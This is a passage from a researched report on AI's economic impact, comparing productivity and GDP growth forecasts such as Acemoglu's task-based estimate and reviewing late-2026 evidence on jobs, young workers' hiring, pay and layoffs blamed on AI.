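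Among the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains, nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization’s ability to absorb change". That is very close to what Paul David found in electrified factories. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the high-gain group contains only 92 people, who judged both the redesign and its results themselves. Well-run companies may also simply be better both at redesigning workflows and at getting results from AI. McKinsey also earns money by helping companies reorganise.

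Better or cheaper AI could remove some of the obstacles in large firms. About one in five respondents said their organisation limited its use of AI because of running costs. Coding agents have also made some firms less dependent on suppliers, and 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own.

The earnings figure could also be flat even if AI has made the economy more productive. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them all to lower their prices, and their customers would get most of the benefit.

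## How much economic growth would there be?

Forecasts of how much AI will raise American productivity over ten years range from less than 1% to about 20%. Many of the economists making these forecasts multiply estimates of the same few quantities, so a reader can see which estimates they disagree on.

The forecasts use different measures of growth. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, which rises when people find better methods or get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, mainly reflects better methods. GDP is total output, so it also depends on how many people work. Better methods usually encourage firms to buy more equipment, so a rise in TFP tends to bring a larger rise in labour productivity.

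### Hulten's theorem

Most of the modest forecasts use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an activity accounts for 5% of GDP and somebody finds a way to do it for 20% less. The saving is worth 1% of GDP, and the labour and capital it frees can produce something else, so TFP rises by about 1%. In general:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

The share of GDP already accounts for how cheaper contracts lead to cheaper buildings and then to cheaper hotel rooms, so nobody has to trace those effects separately. But the theorem assumes competitive markets and small changes. If an activity becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes too, and the simple multiplication can be far off.

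### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to what AI might do within ten years.

Acemoglu started with the share of work exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to judge how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could do, allowing for some extra software built around the models. Acemoglu counted only the tasks where AI could do more than half the work. He grouped them into occupations, weighted each occupation by its total wages, and got 19.9%. He assumed that the same share of GDP was exposed.

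Firms won't automate a task if the AI costs more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied this 23% to all exposed tasks, which left tasks that account for 4.6% of GDP. He admits that this was "not an innocuous step", since the share could well be different for AI that works with text, but he had no other estimate.

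For the cost saving, he averaged two experiments. AI made people about 40% more productive at professional writing and 14% more productive at customer service, which gives 27%. Labour is only a little over half of what these tasks cost, because they also use computers, offices and other capital, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%. The whole calculation is then:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

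Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects GDP to rise by more, between 1.1% and 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

Acemoglu warns repeatedly that these numbers are only suggestive. If AI did all the labour in the affected tasks for free, the labour saving would be 100% instead of 27%, but TFP would still rise by only about 2.5%, because the tasks make up 4.6% of GDP. Under this method, AI can't produce rapid growth just by getting better at the work it already does, but would have to become worth using for many more tasks.

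### Where the larger numbers come from

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) doubles Acemoglu's estimate of the exposed share to 40% without any new data. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five bands, according to whether AI could do none of the task, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of it. For convenience, they also scored the bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, argues that Acemoglu mistook these scores for percentages. On that reading, AI could do exactly half of each task in the middle band, so Acemoglu left those tasks out, and Arnon put them back in. Arnon seems to be right about the mistake, since Acemoglu's paper describes the bands as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

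Arnon kept the 23% but assumed that the labour saving would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and he added a timetable for adoption. He projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.2 at the peak in 2032. This would make TFP 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, changed three of Acemoglu's inputs and got ten times his result. They took an exposed share of 60% from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires. They assumed that firms could profitably automate 50% of exposed tasks within ten years, because computing costs have been falling by 22% a year. They also raised the labour saving to 40%, partly by including an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had left this experiment out because the task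 was so narrow. With labour at 57% of costs, the result is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year. The exposed share contributes most to the difference. It is also the weakest input, because the 60% is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar. Their argument about computing costs is stronger. Acemoglu objects that cheaper chips don't make automation cheaper to the same degree, since it needs other things too, but his main estimate assumes that falling costs will make no further tasks worth automating for ten years. With other plausible inputs, Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

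They also estimated growth by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI does as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it does as much as computers and the internet did in the United States around 2000, the increase will be 0.8 points. These estimates assume that AI will match the earlier technologies and are not evidence that it will.

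In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) replaced the 23% with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. They assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive, and count the whole gain as TFP because someone who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed in fields such as finance and software, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

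The projections cover three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. Across these scenarios, the share of American firms using AI intensively in 2034 ranges from 30% to about 60%. Annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain rises by 0.4 percentage points in the slow case and 1.3 in the fast one. In Japan and Italy, where fewer industries are exposed to AI and adoption is slower, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 points.

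The slow case is the closest to a numerical estimate of the normal technology view, but it also assumes that AI stays at roughly the level of 2023's language models. The other two assume better software as well as faster adoption, so the gap between 0.4 and 1.3 overstates the effect of adoption speed alone.

Goldman Sachs published the most optimistic of the well-known forecasts. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, 2023) estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. The bank's economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. Productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022.

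Goldman Sachs expects the 1.5 points in the decade after AI is in widespread use, though people often quote the figure as if that decade had started in 2023. In a later forecast, it expected the first measurable effect on American GDP in 2027, and only 0.4 points of extra growth by 2034. Much of the apparent disagreement between Goldman and the cautious economists is therefore about when the decade begins.

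*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates an even larger total, about 20% over ten years. It reports experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers who used AI models of different sizes, projects the trend forward to an average productivity gain of 175%, and puts this into Acemoglu's formula. The calculation omits the 23%, so it assumes that firms will automate every exposed task. It also treats a 175% productivity gain as a 175% cost saving, but no saving can exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much costs about 64% less per unit. Using 64% brings the total down to about 7%, and restoring the 23% brings it below 2%.

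### The newest forecasts

The main official forecast is close to the cautious end of the range. The US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the next decade, according to the think tank Third Way, which cites the Office's February 2026 outlook.

Economists who answer surveys seem more hopeful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario that a team at Yale built from a survey of economists and technologists. In it, productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. If the workforce also grew, GDP would grow faster than the 2.5% expected in the Institute's survey. The Yale scenario is a favourable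 one, in which displaced workers move gradually into new jobs and employment stays full.

The economist Jonathan Haskel uses a different method called growth accounting. He projects how much firms will invest in software, research, data and other assets that AI improves, then estimates what that investment will contribute to growth. His central estimate is up to 1 percentage point a year of extra labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to the abstract of a talk on the website of MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

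The table puts the forecasts in common units. Where a forecaster gave only an annual figure, the last column compounds it.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in points | Higher after ten years by |
|---|---|---|
| **TFP** | | |
| Acemoglu, United States | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Congressional Budget Office, United States | 0.1 | 1% |
| Arnon, United States | 0.15 on average | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, United States | 0.3–0.7 | 3–7% |
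| Aghion and Bunel, task method | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | 7% (range 0.7–13%) |
| **Labour productivity** | | |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States and Britain | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
| Aghion and Bunel, historical comparison | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |
| Haskel, United States | Up to 1 | Up to 10% |
| Goldman Sachs in 2023, United States | 1.5, once AI is widespread | 16% |
| **GDP** | | |
| Acemoglu, United States | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.6% |
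| Arnon, United States | 0.15 on average | 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs's later forecast, United States | 0.4 by 2034 | — |

Aghion and Bunel's two methods give roughly the same forecast when both are expressed as labour productivity. If labour receives about 60% of national income and firms invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output, a TFP gain of 0.68 points becomes a labour productivity gain of about 1.1 points.

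The low forecasts also give Narayanan and Kapoor only limited support. Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because he thinks AI will affect few tasks and save a modest amount on each. In Arnon's forecast, the economy is less than 4% more productive in 2075, long after adoption has levelled off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small effects for years, but they also expect AI eventually to transform the economy as electricity did. That implies a small effect in the first decade and a much larger one later, which none of these forecasts shows.

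### What an extra half point is worth

Small differences in growth add up over time. The last column of this table assumes that productivity would otherwise grow by 1.8% a year, the recent US average.

| Extra growth a year | After ten years | After twenty years | Time for productivity to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 39 years |
| 0.1 points | 1.0% | 2.0% | 37 years |
| 0.5 points | 5.1% | 10.5% | 30 years |
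| 1.5 points | 16.1% | 34.7% | 21 years |

Hardly anyone would notice if living standards grew by an extra 0.1 percentage points a year, but an extra 1.5 points would be extraordinary if it lasted for twenty years. Filippucci and colleagues report that computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. But according to Aghion and Bunel's data, productivity growth then fell from 2.2% a year in 1996–2007 to 1.0% in 2008–2017.

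Aghion and Bunel expect automating production to stop adding to growth once every firm that can use the technology has adopted it, though the economy would stay richer. Arnon forecasts a small permanent increase in annual growth, just under 0.04 percentage points, because the industries that gain most from AI also tend to grow faster than the rest of the economy even without it.

### The productivity J-curve

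Official statistics may understate AI's economic value at first. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which is part of GDP, but if the firm spends a year redesigning its work around AI, they mostly record the wages as an ordinary cost.

Imagine a firm whose 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to rewrite procedures and train the others. If the remaining 90 produce $9 million worth, the firm's measured productivity falls by 10%, because the ten employees' work is valuable but isn't counted as output. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs, and the new procedures let them produce $11 million worth. Measured productivity is now 10% higher than at the start, but the improvement seems to have required no investment because the statistics left out the two years of work behind it. Economists call this dip and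 later rise the productivity J-curve.

The J-curve would apply to the electrified factories Paul David studied, because their owners had to plan new layouts and retrain workers as well as buy motors. Goldman Sachs likewise expects firms to invest heavily in equipment, software and staff before AI has much effect. It notes that electricity and personal computers each set off an investment boom of as much as 2% of American GDP.

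The theory gives little indication of how long the dip lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as a reason to expect decades of delay. Aghion and Bunel also use electricity as a guide and assume a lag of about thirty years, but they count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent. They therefore expect AI to raise productivity within the next few years. Counting the same lag from ChatGPT's release would put the gains in the 2050s.

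The J-curve can also become an excuse, since productivity would look just as weak at first if AI simply wasn't very useful. One way to tell the difference is to check whether firms are reorganising. In McKinsey's survey, only about a quarter of respondents outside the most successful group said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows. If most firms have barely started to reorganise, the cost of reorganising can't yet be hiding a large gain from AI, and most of any productivity dip may still be ahead.

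### American productivity so far

In October 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that American labour productivity had grown about 2% a year over the previous five years, up from about 1.5% before the pandemic. The OECD reports that American productivity grew 2.2% in 2024, compared with 0.2% in the European Union. Its early estimates for 2025 show productivity growing in most member countries and accelerating markedly in the European Union.

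Some people credit AI with the improvement, as the newsletter essay *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* does. The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause. Goldman's five-year period began about two years before ChatGPT's release, and even at the end of 2025 only about 18% of American firms used AI.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman had found no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy, though it had found gains of about 30% in two areas of work. The OECD writes that recent productivity figures may partly reflect AI, but that clear signs of this are hard to find in official statistics. Productivity growth varies from year to year by far more than the 0.1 or 0.2 points that Acemoglu, Arnon and the Congressional Budget Office expect, so the data can't yet be used to prove them right or wrong, though an extra 1.5 points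 would be much easier to see.

Workers' estimates suggest a larger effect than the cautious forecasts do. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of work hours that Americans said AI saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. If people had used all of that time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth. In Acemoglu's formula, saving 2.2% of all labour would raise TFP by about 1.2%, nearly twice the gain he expects over a decade. So he may be too pessimistic, but workers may also overestimate the time they save, or not use all of it to produce more.

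Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, even if nobody ever uses its AI. Once the data centre is running, its chips count as capital, so they can raise output per worker without raising total factor productivity. According to Fortune, analysts in March 2026 expected the largest technology companies to spend $667 billion on equipment and buildings that year, 62% more than in 2025.

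Economists disagree about how much this spending has added to growth. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was responsible for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up 4% of GDP. Without it, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%, according to a post by Furman on X quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, says that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

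Much of the difference comes from imports. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* explains that imported parts make up roughly 75% of the cost of a data centre. A $100 million data centre therefore adds $100 million to investment, but statisticians subtract $75 million for imports, which leaves $25 million. Furman's figure includes spending on imported equipment. It also covers all information technology spending, including a lot that has little to do with AI. But subtracting imports still leaves a quarter of the spending, so imports alone don't explain Hatzius's figure of zero. Neither figure measures whether the people using AI are producing more.

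Goldman Sachs' own projections don't include an imminent boom. In October 2025 the bank expected productivity growth to average about 1.7% a year through 2029, slower than in the previous five years, and 1.9% in the early 2030s. It named faster adoption and artificial general intelligence as the main reasons growth might be higher. Almost a year later, the bank's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) called the transition "a multi-decade structural shift rather than an overnight revolution".

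### What the calculation leaves out

The task method counts only savings on work that people already do. In 1890 it would have been a poor way to forecast the effects of electricity, because it would have included cheaper lighting but not the radio. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could in principle raise productivity by more than all the savings on old tasks, but he assumes AI will create no significant new tasks within ten years. That may be reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it becomes less reasonable with each further decade.

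Acemoglu also points out that some new products make people worse off. A company might use AI to manipulate customers or keep them addicted, and criminals might use it to attack computer systems. Such uses can raise revenue, and therefore GDP, while reducing people's welfare. So if forecasters included new products in the calculation, GDP would be a worse guide to how much people had gained.

Faster science is probably the larger omission. Automating production raises output once, but Aghion and Bunel expect AI to raise the growth rate permanently by helping people find new ideas. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. Neither they nor Arnon quantify this effect, and Acemoglu assumes it will be zero for ten years.

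The usual reply is that ideas still have to go through slower stages. A program can suggest millions of materials, but somebody has to make and test them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by the economist Charles Jones on these slow stages, or "weak links", which can keep growth from accelerating even when AI automates much of research and production. It also cites a model in which growth explodes despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, a question theory can't settle.

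The calculations also rely on old evidence about AI. Eloundou and colleagues judged what the models of 2023, with some extra software, could do. The experiments on writing, customer service and programming used early versions of ChatGPT and similar tools. By February 2026, METR had found that some models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours. A new assessment would probably find more exposed tasks and larger savings.

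Acemoglu's main defence is that the early experiments tested relatively easy work. AI can surpass people where it can learn from clear results, as AlphaFold did. In much professional work, nobody records which decisions turned out well, so AI has to learn by copying people's choices and is less likely to surpass them. If that is right, the tasks that become exposed to AI with later models will bring smaller savings than the first ones did. The defence is weaker where a system can keep trying until its code passes a test.

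Hulten's theorem also becomes less reliable as the effects of AI grow. Acemoglu thinks that most tasks complement one another, so firms can't easily make up for too little of one with more of another. A company that gets its reports written for free still has to pay for the meetings to discuss them. As writing gets cheaper, its share of costs shrinks, and further improvements in writing matter less. The original 4.6% would then overstate the gains from ever-better AI, unless AI also took over complementary tasks such as the meetings. If AI took over nearly all tasks, a calculation that multiplies a few small shares would no longer describe the economy.

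Aghion and Bunel think weak competition could make even their own forecast too optimistic. They argue that a few companies came to dominate the internet economy and discouraged new firms, which helps explain why American productivity growth slowed after its boom. In AI, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft have been dominant from the start, and they are among the few large firms that control most of the data and computing power it needs. If they use that position to keep rivals out, the gains could be smaller or end sooner than the task method predicts.

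## What has happened to jobs so far?

By late 2026, economists had found no broad loss of jobs to AI in the United States. They did find that employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work AI does well, but they disagreed about how much of the decline AI had caused.

If AI spreads gradually, workers' tasks should change first, then the kinds of people employers hire, and only a few occupations should lose many jobs. Rapid replacement should instead cause broad job losses soon after AI becomes able to do the work. A stable labour market is therefore evidence against rapid replacement in work that AI can already do, such as answering routine customer questions. It is weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the largest changes only once AI surpasses people at nearly everything.

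### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the same task ratings that Acemoglu used in his growth forecast, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

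Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If employment in both sets of jobs had started at 100, it would have ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Roughly half of this widely quoted 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as home health aide. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

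The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but there was no such pattern where users mostly work through tasks with Claude.

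One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what they learn on the job. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, describes a related problem among medical coders, who translate hospital records into standard codes. AI now does the simpler tasks that beginners used to learn on, so hospitals may need more expertise while training fewer experts.

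The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, it lagged by only 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The results differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the Census survey grew much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones.

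Part of the disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Some young people who would once have taken an office job at a bank may also now be taking one at a hospital. If so, some of the apparent job loss in the ADP data is a move between industries.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the ADP figures every month. In its October 2026 release, employment of young women had fallen over the past year by 5.4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young men had fallen by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and risen by 1.1% in the least exposed. AI exposure seems to explain little of young women's recent losses, since they lost jobs in both groups of occupations.

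### Why total employment looks calm

Young workers are too small a group to change total employment much. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Lab's sample when ChatGPT appeared, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers removes less than 0.5% of all jobs over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied grew by about 6% in that time, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

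Young people who aren't hired for office jobs don't necessarily become unemployed, because they may work in a shop, go back to university or stop looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They chose summer because unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year workplaces used AI enough for an effect to be visible.

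Fairlie and Wu found no jump in young graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official definition of unemployment leaves out some graduates who say they want a job. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found more damage by comparing graduates in different subjects. Among those with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. Both findings could be right, because an accounting graduate who works in a restaurant counts as employed, and losses in a few subjects can disappear in an average for all graduates.

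The Budget Lab at Yale studies the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the jobs at greatest risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by the study's researchers, reports no such decline in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

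The occupational mix is good evidence against mass replacement, but it can't show changes in who gets hired within an occupation. If an accounting firm replaces two junior accountants with two senior ones, it still employs the same number of accountants.

In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. That would fit the ADP data. But jobs that employers never created are harder to count than jobs they cut, because any total depends on an assumption about how many people they would otherwise have hired.

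### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Most of these studies compare jobs by their exposure to AI, whether or not anyone in them uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead compares Danish workers and workplaces that used chatbots with similar ones that didn't. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces and 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation.

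Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had no measurable effect on people's earnings or hours, even for those who used them every day. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. But at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking the AI's output. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. This is close to what the normal technology view predicts for the early years.

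Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots did not cut more jobs held by young people, or hire fewer young people, than workplaces that didn't. If AI were already doing junior employees' work, we would expect the firms using it to need fewer of them.

AI could still be responsible. Employers might stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they don't use it yet. A firm that benefits from AI might also take customers from a rival, which then cuts jobs. And the Danish records end in December 2024, when most companies were using chatbots rather than agents that can finish a long task alone.

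### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The American economy changed in several other ways around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether some of these changes could explain their results by adding information about each occupation to their calculation. The table shows the estimated difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

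| Also taking account of | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 (could be chance) |

Economists at Google blamed the young-worker gap on the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, according to Fortune. But controlling for interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. This test may miss how higher rates affected office work, since it measures sensitivity from events before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. However, the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

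Another explanation for the young-worker gap is that companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped hiring. *Where Are the Jobs?* (Richter, 2026) describes this pattern in professional and business services, which includes many technology jobs. Employment there hit its low point in October 2025, and by September 2026 it was 123,000 higher than a year earlier. If the gap were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have stopped widening as employment recovered, but it was still widening in mid-2026. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also barely changes the estimated gap.

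The ADP data include a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. By November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly its 2018–2019 level, so the end of the boom does not fully explain the fall since then.

Controlling for education changes the estimate more than anything else in the table, but the change is hard to interpret because exposed jobs usually require degrees. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates never make up more than 35% of workers. If school closures during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is more accurate. But AI may affect graduates precisely because it is good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

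Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs that people can do from home are largely those that AI can help with. Considered separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the paper considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

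Supervising beginners is harder when nobody is in the office, and they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers have a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors, compared with similar firms.

The timing of the decline in the junior share of hiring fits remote work better than AI. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Deming, 2026) reports that this share was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT was released. *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI* (Temple University, 2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu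 also found some evidence of higher unemployment in the summer of 2026 where remote work was more available.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found a gap in jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and identified juniors by their position and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and identified them by age.

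Remote work probably explains the beginning of the decline better than AI does, because the decline began before ChatGPT existed. Even the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the declines before 2024 mainly to other causes. It is less obvious why remote work would keep widening the gap into 2026, several years after offices adopted it, while AI was spreading and improving. AI may well have caused some of the later widening, but nobody has established how much.

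### Pay

Employers could also respond to AI by paying workers less rather than employing fewer. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wages grew more slowly in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but found no effect on employment. The difference in wage growth was 6.7 percentage points, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, which the economist Ben Zipperer thinks is too few to be convincing.

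Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that the job site Indeed found a 5.7% premium in advertised pay for jobs exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. The premium fell to 2.4% when each job title was compared with its own past and seniority was taken into account, which suggests that much of the original premium reflects a shift towards senior roles. Advertisements also show only what employers offer new staff, and existing staff may get smaller rises.

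In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relationship between AI exposure and base pay, which matches neither of these findings. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence of an effect on wages yet, but he expects AI eventually to affect American wages more than employment.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

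Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts companies announce and the reasons they give. Companies cited AI for 116,175 cuts in the first eight months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Business Today. Those cuts were about 22% of all announced cuts, but equaled less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States.

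A company may blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway, which critics call "AI washing". Investors would probably rather hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that its managers hired too many people. Even when a company doesn't intend to mislead, its job cuts often have no single cause, because it is adopting AI while also cutting costs and changing strategy.

Block, a payments company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams to do more. Amazon announced more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and the end of January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said they were meant to reduce bureaucracy, according to Fortune. Meta planned smaller teams supported by AI, then scaled back part of the plan because of worries about productivity, reliability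 and security, as well as resistance from employees. Meta's experience suggests that a plan to replace people with AI is weak evidence that AI can do their jobs.

New York State now asks employers, in the notice they file before a mass layoff, to check a box if automation was a reason. Companies may be more careful in a statement to the government than in one to investors. But a checked box doesn't show how many of the jobs AI replaced, and a firm that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to file a notice.

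### What the studies could miss

Freelancers, including many copywriters and translators, may be the easiest workers to replace, because a client can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone. Narayanan says the number of translators has stayed stable, but that number would still include a translator who had lost half their clients. Payroll records don't cover freelancers, layoff counts rarely do, and household surveys count anyone with a little paid work as employed.

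Small or scattered losses are also easy to miss. Household surveys include few young people in any one occupation, so estimates for these groups vary a lot by chance. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that unemployment and benefit claims also respond to recessions, natural disasters and the seasons, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of AI adoption across many different workplaces. The Danish study could have missed a 1% fall in hours, which would matter a lot if it happened every year.

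Data on job advertisements are available sooner than most other data, but they can be misleading. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September. Hiring practices are unlikely to have changed that much in two months. Employers may also use AI to write more advertisements for jobs they have little intention of filling.

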